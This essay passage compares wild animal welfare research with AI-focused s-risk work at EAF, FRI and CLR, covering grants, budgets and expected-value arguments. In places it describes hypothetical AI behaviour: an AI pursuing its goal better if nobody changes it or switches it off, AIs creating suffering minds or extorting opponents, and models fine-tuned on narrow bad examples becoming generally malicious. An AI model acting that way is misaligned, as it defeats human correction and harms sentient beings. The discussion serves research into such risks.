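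The research changed more slowly. Wild Animal Initiative's *Six-month progress update* (July 2019) still described secondary studies (literature reviews, models and cost-effectiveness estimates) similar to WASR's. In 2021 WAI began making grants to scientists, who could collect new data.

WAI inherited people, questions and early papers from the project that EAF had housed. For example, WASR suggested contraception in 2017 as a humane alternative to killing, and Wild Animal Initiative's *Library* includes a 2024 *BioScience* paper on the subject by three of its researchers. But Utility Farm was an equal part of WAI's origins and supplied its first director. WAI built the grants programme and most of its scientific network after it had left EAF, with funding from other sources.

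### Funding and results since 2021

Much of that money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, which gave $3.5 million in 2021 and later stopped funding wild animal welfare. Wild Animal Initiative (2024) called the decision unexpected and resolved to depend less on any single funder. That winter it tried to raise $240,000 from donors who gave $10,000 or less. Its *Quick facts* now lists the Effective Altruism Animal Welfare Fund, Animal Charity Evaluators' fund for recommended charities, and the Navigation Fund among its main supporters.

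Even so, WAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.8 million, more than a hundred times the grant that supported WASR in 2017. According to *Wild Animal Initiative*, a 2025 evaluation by Animal Charity Evaluators, WAI had awarded $4.7 million to 72 research projects and published 16 peer-reviewed papers since 2023. Animal Charity Evaluators recommended WAI to donors every year from 2021 to 2025.

Most of the grants have gone to research on vertebrates. When a donor asked for a breakdown, Wild Animal Initiative (WAI) reported $4.9 million for vertebrates and $0.46 million for invertebrates since the programme began. Invertebrates, which make up nearly all of the affected animals, therefore received less than a tenth of the money. WAI replied that many of the methods will also apply to other animals, and that its support for invertebrate projects had almost doubled in two years.

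Some of the new work addresses the gap in Tomasik's argument about early deaths. WAI developed a measure called welfare expectancy, which combines an animal's welfare at each age into an estimate for its whole life. Suppose the first month of life is worth −2, and the rest is worth +30 to an animal that survives that month. If 10% of the young survive it, the average life is worth −2 + 0.1 × 30, or +1. If only 5% do, it is worth −0.5. These numbers are invented, and scientists need reliable ways of measuring welfare at each age to replace them with real ones.

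Progress on those is slow. Animal Charity Evaluators credited WAI's own researchers with two validated welfare metrics and a third nearly complete. The work included tests of oxidative status, a chemical sign of stress, and a study of house sparrows. There was little evidence that other scientists were using WAI's tools yet. The evaluators estimated that $1 million spent across WAI's programmes produces about five completed grant projects, four papers from them and one new metric, but they could not estimate how much suffering this prevents. In a speculative model, WAI was plausibly competitive with charities that help animals more directly. The evaluators gave that result little weight and relied more on the reasoning behind WAI's strategy.

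That reasoning is sensible but incomplete. A few researchers can't study millions of species, and universities have the laboratories and field sites to do more. However, WAI also needs wildlife managers and governments to act on what scientists find, and it has little control over them. They are most likely to act when doing so also benefits people, as reducing rat populations would.

Wild Animal Initiative (WAI) planned to continue the sparrow study in 2025, model how contraception affects a population, look for better ways to help insects on farms, and review past interventions such as the eradication of the New World screwworm, a parasitic fly. Animal Charity Evaluators judged that WAI could effectively use up to $6.9 million a year in 2026 and 2027. With extra money, WAI would first hire someone to raise funds from foundations. It would then work with Conservation X Labs on a workshop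 and a prize for research on rodent contraception, and after that fund research fellows and hubs at up to five universities.

By 2026 researchers on most WAI-funded projects had not yet published their results, and few of the projects built on one another. WAI has therefore redesigned its grants so that researchers first validate a measure of a species' welfare, then study how food, disease and other conditions affect that welfare, and only then test an intervention in the field. It plans to offer the first grants for these trials in 2027, but it doesn't yet have the measures and ecological knowledge to test any intervention.

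## Why AI came first: the arguments, the plans and the budgets

Even in his 2009 essay on wild animals, Tomasik put the future first. He called the present suffering in nature tragic, but wrote that it "pales by comparison" with the good or harm that people with advanced technology might do. They might reshape other planets to support life, send microbes into space to start evolution elsewhere, or run computer simulations containing sentient minds. His first priority was to make sure future people use their intelligence to prevent wild animal suffering rather than multiply it.

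FRI shared this concern, but its writers came to think that most of the suffering at stake lay in futures shaped by AI.

### From scale to AI

The general argument is in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote when the institute was still called FRI. They first argue that if humans or machines settle space, there may be vastly more minds than have ever existed, and even a small proportion of unhappy ones could suffer more in total than all the animals on Earth. In one of their examples, an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that contains 10³⁵ happy ones. They count this event as an s-risk even though only about one being in ten billion is unhappy.

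They then argue that disaster could happen in many ways. An AI might create workers that can suffer, or simulate whole planets in detail. In a conflict, one side might threaten to create suffering to extort a more compassionate opponent. Each scenario is speculative, but only one has to happen. If there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10%. The real routes are not independent, though, because most of them require machines that can suffer. If no machine can, none of those routes is possible.

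Althaus and Gloor also thought others were neglecting these risks. Few people like to think about vast suffering, and those who worked on the far future mostly wanted to prevent human extinction. No other organisation had made s-risks its main focus, so Althaus and Gloor expected some good opportunities to be easy to find. They thought it might be easier to avoid the worst outcomes than to create an ideal world, which requires getting nearly everything right.

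But neglect is a weak reason for ranking AI above wild animals. Eskander estimated that everyone working on wild animal suffering had less than $250,000 a year in total, and FRI alone planned to spend more than that in 2018.

Gloor argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI deserved priority because it was "the ultimate lever" for influencing the future. He thought that machines might well surpass human intelligence this century, and cited a survey in which the median answer from leading AI researchers was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Such a machine could pursue almost any goal better if nobody changed that goal or switched the machine off, and if it controlled more resources, including those in space. Its original goal could therefore shape the future for millions of years, whereas the effects of most other good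 works fade as laws and institutions change or collapse.

He did not conclude that every altruist should work on AI. His tentative list of useful projects included raising awareness of anti-speciesism and of suffering in "weird" minds, so some animal advocacy could serve the same purpose. But he warned that human values may not affect an AI at all if researchers never learn how to build values into one.

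### Wild animals as a warning

In this argument, wild animals are evidence of what can go wrong. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to spread, whether or not it causes suffering. Animals feel hunger, pain and fear because these feelings helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. Althaus and Gloor compared this with an AI that pursues some goal without concern for feelings. Such an AI would create minds that suffer if doing so helped even slightly towards its goal.

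Althaus and Gloor wrote only that evolution "weakly" supports this worry, which seems about right. Evolution shows that an indifferent process can produce suffering on a huge scale. But it acted on animals whose feelings guide their behavior, while an engineer can often do a job with a machine that presumably feels nothing. Althaus and Gloor also conceded that indifferent processes may produce happy minds, as natural selection did. Their comparison does not require suffering to exceed happiness in nature, so Groff and Ng's correction does not undermine it.

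The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also counts the spread of wildlife through the universe as an s-risk in its own right. It classes this risk as incidental because the suffering would be a side effect of something else that people or machines were trying to do. Detailed simulations of evolution belong to the same class. An AI might run them to estimate how often intelligent aliens arise, and each run could recreate millions of years of wild animal suffering. The guide also warns that a future civilisation might not prevent avoidable suffering, for reasons similar to those that allow wild animal suffering to persist on Earth.

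Tomasik estimates that Earth has 10¹⁸ insects, so someone would have to stock ten million planets with as many insects as Earth to match the 10²⁵ in Althaus and Gloor's example. One new planet full of starving animals would be terrible, but it might not count as an s-risk, because Althaus and Gloor measure an s-risk against all the suffering we should expect in the future.

### A comparison in numbers

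A made-up comparison shows how strongly scale favours work on AI. Suppose that a programme could prevent all the suffering of 10¹⁶ insects, the expected number of sentient insects in Tomasik's calculation. Suppose also that an s-risk would involve 10²⁵ beings, each suffering as badly and for as long as one of the insects. If work on AI lowers the probability of this outcome by *p*, it prevents the suffering of *p* × 10²⁵ beings in expectation. It therefore prevents more expected suffering than the insect programme if *p* is more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

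The calculation gives every being equal weight. Tomasik's figure already allows for doubt about whether insects are sentient, so a fair comparison would discount digital minds too. If there is only a 1% chance that they can suffer, work on AI has to lower the risk by one in ten million to match the insect programme. If each of them would also suffer only a thousandth as much as an insect, the required reduction rises to one in 10,000. Nobody knows which theory of consciousness is right, but Gloor defended the possibility of digital suffering by pointing out that several leading theories allow for it. Functionalism, for example, holds that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of.

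The calculation also assumes that the work makes the disaster less likely. Suppose a research project will change the probability of the disaster by one in a million, with a 51% chance of lowering it and a 49% chance of raising it. On average it lowers the probability by one in 50 million, which is still 20 times better than the insect programme. If the chance of lowering it is two percentage points smaller, at 49%, the project on average does 20 times as much harm as the insect programme does good.

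The insect programme might also backfire, as Delon and Purves argued large interventions in nature could. But its errors would be smaller, and biologists could discover some of them by studying the animals, whereas nobody can observe whether a disaster in the distant future has become slightly less likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reported that CLR was developing ways to tell whether interventions, including its own two main lines of research, will reduce s-risks or make things worse.

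Finally, the comparison relies on very small probabilities. Critics call such reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. Gloor replied that AI and space settlement are realistic and fit the known laws of physics. This is a good defence of the claim that the disaster is possible, and EAF did not think its probability was minute. It estimated that very bad futures were about 100 times less likely than very good ones. But a donation has to change this probability by more than one in a billion, and Gloor did not estimate that change in his reply.

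Gloor avoided tiny probabilities in a later comparison, *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. He imagined a 10% chance that life on Earth goes on as it is, with most wild animals dying before they can reproduce, and a 10% chance that settlers or machines fill space with suffering. In this example, lowering the second probability by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every future of the first kind into a paradise. That result follows from how he set up the example, but one percentage point is ten million times as much as one in a billion, and a small institute can hardly expect to achieve a reduction that large. Gloor also wrote that there were many arguments for work that reliably reduces suffering in the short run.

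### EAF's own comparison

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) ranked the two causes explicitly in its *Donation Recommendations 2018*. It considered it "very plausible" that wild animals accounted for most of the world's suffering at the time. But it thought that some s-risks were larger still and that EAF had a significant chance of affecting them. Helping wild animals might improve the far future indirectly, for instance by making people more compassionate, but EAF thought that campaigns to widen people's moral concern directly would do this more reliably.

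EAF thought the best argument for funding work on wild animals was that efforts to influence the far future are bound to fail, perhaps because we have no idea what their effects will be. A donor who believed this could give to WASR, Utility Farm or Animal Ethics, another group that works on the problem. EAF admitted that it had not systematically investigated which projects reduce the most suffering if one ignores the far future. Its decision therefore rested on the view that something else was more important, not on an assessment of wild animal work itself.

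EAF also admitted that it was hard to find projects it could be confident would reduce s-risks. WASR had the same difficulty with wild animals. EAF concluded that donors should fund more research, and it recommended itself ahead of every other organisation. This conclusion suited EAF but was not necessarily wrong, because research is a sensible place to start if nobody knows what to do, and hardly anyone else was doing this research. For donors who preferred another organisation, EAF suggested the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe.

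EAF gave donors these reasons late in the process, and they may not be the ones that persuaded the staff. In the first half of 2017, EAF surveyed FRI's researchers on basic strategic questions to set its priorities. It later called the results useful, though perhaps not worth the time they took, but did not report them in its review for that year.

### Money in 2018

At the end of 2017, the Effective Altruism Foundation drew up this provisional budget for the following year:

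| Project | Budget (CHF) | Share | Full-time posts | Reserves (CHF) | Months covered | Funding gap (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 318,188 | 33% | 5–9 | 417,281 | 16 | 60,000 |
| Community building | 268,571 | 28% | 3–4 | 239,194 | 11 | 160,000 |
| Fundraising, including REG | 229,664 | 24% | 3–4 | 210,590 | 11 | 130,000 |
| WASR | 137,257 | 14% | 2.5 | 15,000 | 1 | 160,000 |

WASR's budget was less than half of FRI's, but it funded fewer positions, at a similar cost per position. FRI's reserves would have lasted over a year without another donation, while WASR had enough for about a month and needed to raise more than its annual budget.

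FRI's money funded more than work on AI. Its researchers also planned to study population ethics, people's moral attitudes, and decision theory, which is about what it means to choose rationally. The table therefore compares wild animals with a wider programme on future suffering.

The earmarking rule is better evidence of EAF's priorities than the size of the budgets. EAF planned to put most gifts without a stated purpose towards community building, FRI or new projects. These gifts could not go to WASR, and EAF left WASR's funding gap out of its fundraising target of €300,000. EAF had praised this research when it kept the project, so it evidently thought the work was good but not important enough to pay for from general funds.

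The rule had one advantage for people who cared about wild animals. If a donor earmarked CHF 10,000 for FRI, EAF could then give FRI CHF 10,000 less from its general funds, so the gift might not increase FRI's budget. EAF warned donors about this. WASR received nothing from EAF's general funds that could be cut, so the whole gift was extra money for wild animal research. EAF also could not move the money to AI if its priorities changed.

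### How the mission narrowed

In 2017 EAF described its vision as a world without extreme suffering and a fulfilling life for all sentient beings. It promised "special attention" to s-risks, but the vision was still broad enough to include wild animals. A year later, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) said it was focusing on the worst s-risks from advanced AI, and its plans did not include wild animals. It planned to spend $925,000 in 2019 and employ the equivalent of 12 full-time staff to do research, coordinate other researchers and make grants. It would continue fundraising for other charities but not expand that work.

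EAF also stopped letting donors earmark gifts for particular projects, though it might make exceptions for large gifts. In the same document, it criticised itself for changing its strategy too slowly. WASR became part of Wild Animal Initiative that January, so EAF no longer needed to budget for it.

EAF had meanwhile opened a fund to support other people's work. In *Launching the EAF Fund*, it said it expected to distribute between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year to reduce the worst s-risks from AI. Even the lower figure was almost three times WASR's budget for 2018. For 2020, after the move to London, EAF budgeted $994,000 for 7.4 full-time-equivalent staff. It now wanted to build a global community of people working on s-risks and listed wild animal welfare among its past work.

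In 2025, one of CLR's two main lines of research was about the "personas" of language models, the bundles of character traits that they pick up in training. CLR helped to discover that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can become malicious in general, and it led work on a way to prevent this. It then narrowed its work further, announcing in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that it would concentrate on malevolent personas.

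The other line of research is about "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two systems that would otherwise fight might agree to accept the result of a simulated fight, so that each gets what it would have won without the damage. CLR published a research agenda on the subject in April 2026, but said it had very few people to carry it out.

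Neither update lists any work on wild animals, and the old comparison with evolution fits this research less well. Althaus and Gloor used wild animals to show how indifference can cause suffering, but CLR now works mainly on malice and conflict, in which an AI might cause suffering deliberately.

EAF's priorities did not determine how much others gave to help wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative's 2024 revenue was about four times what EAF had planned to spend on all its work in 2019.

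### Animals in the far future

Some animal advocates accept that the far future matters most but object to leaving animals out. In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) argue that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, should care about all sentient beings, not just humans and their descendants. If future people are indifferent to animals, they may exploit them more than ever and spread wild animal suffering to new places. *Probability estimate for wild animal welfare prioritization*, a post on the EA Forum, treats wild animal welfare as the long-term branch of animal advocacy and factory farming as the short-term one.

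On this view, EAF was wrong to separate research on wild animals from concern for the long-term future. Someone who worries about the next million years could study wild animals now, so that people know how to help them before anyone takes ecosystems into space. Tomasik made much the same case in his essay.

EAF expected most victims of s-risks to be digital minds rather than humans or animals. Computers might hold far more minds than planets can hold animals, and an AI that could run what it needed on a chip would have little reason to build forests. EAF granted that people who learn to care about animals may find it easier to care about digital minds, and that this could influence how they develop AI. It still preferred more direct methods, such as technical work to prevent conflicts between AI systems.

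This reply is convincing only if digital minds can suffer. If they can't, the numbers that favour AI are far smaller, and animal suffering on other planets becomes one of the main ways the future could go badly. Even then, AI might determine whether anyone settles those planets and what they take with them. So a person could worry mostly about animals and still think AI was the best place to intervene. Horta and Rozas's argument is a stronger reason to include animals in work on the future than to give up work on AI.

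### Tomasik's own donations

Tomasik has never fully settled the matter. Until 2018 he advised donors who shared his values to support FRI. In June 2022 he updated this advice in a short note, which Grilo (2024) reposted in *Brian Tomasik on charity*. For reducing as much expected suffering as possible over the long run, he recommended the Center for Reducing Suffering, another group that works on s-risks, closely followed by CLR. He put the former first because it needed money more. He was an adviser to both groups, so he was not a neutral judge.

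Yet he planned to give his own wealth over time to charities that work mainly or only on animal welfare. He found research on s-risks so abstract that it was hard to know whether it did more good than harm. He wanted some of his money to reduce suffering more concretely, so that he would not feel he was "possibly wasting my life on excessive speculation".

He did not say that animal charities had the higher expected impact. His reasons were partly about how he wanted to live, and a donor who cares only about expected impact could ignore that part. But he also doubted whether s-risk research, which he helped start, does any good, and that doubt matters to such a donor too.

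His favourite was the Humane Slaughter Association, which works on farmed animals. He preferred improving the treatment of animals to campaigning against eating meat, because he still did not know whether eating less meat increases or reduces wild animal suffering. He also gave a little to Animal Ethics, the only group Tomasik lists under wild animal suffering on his website.
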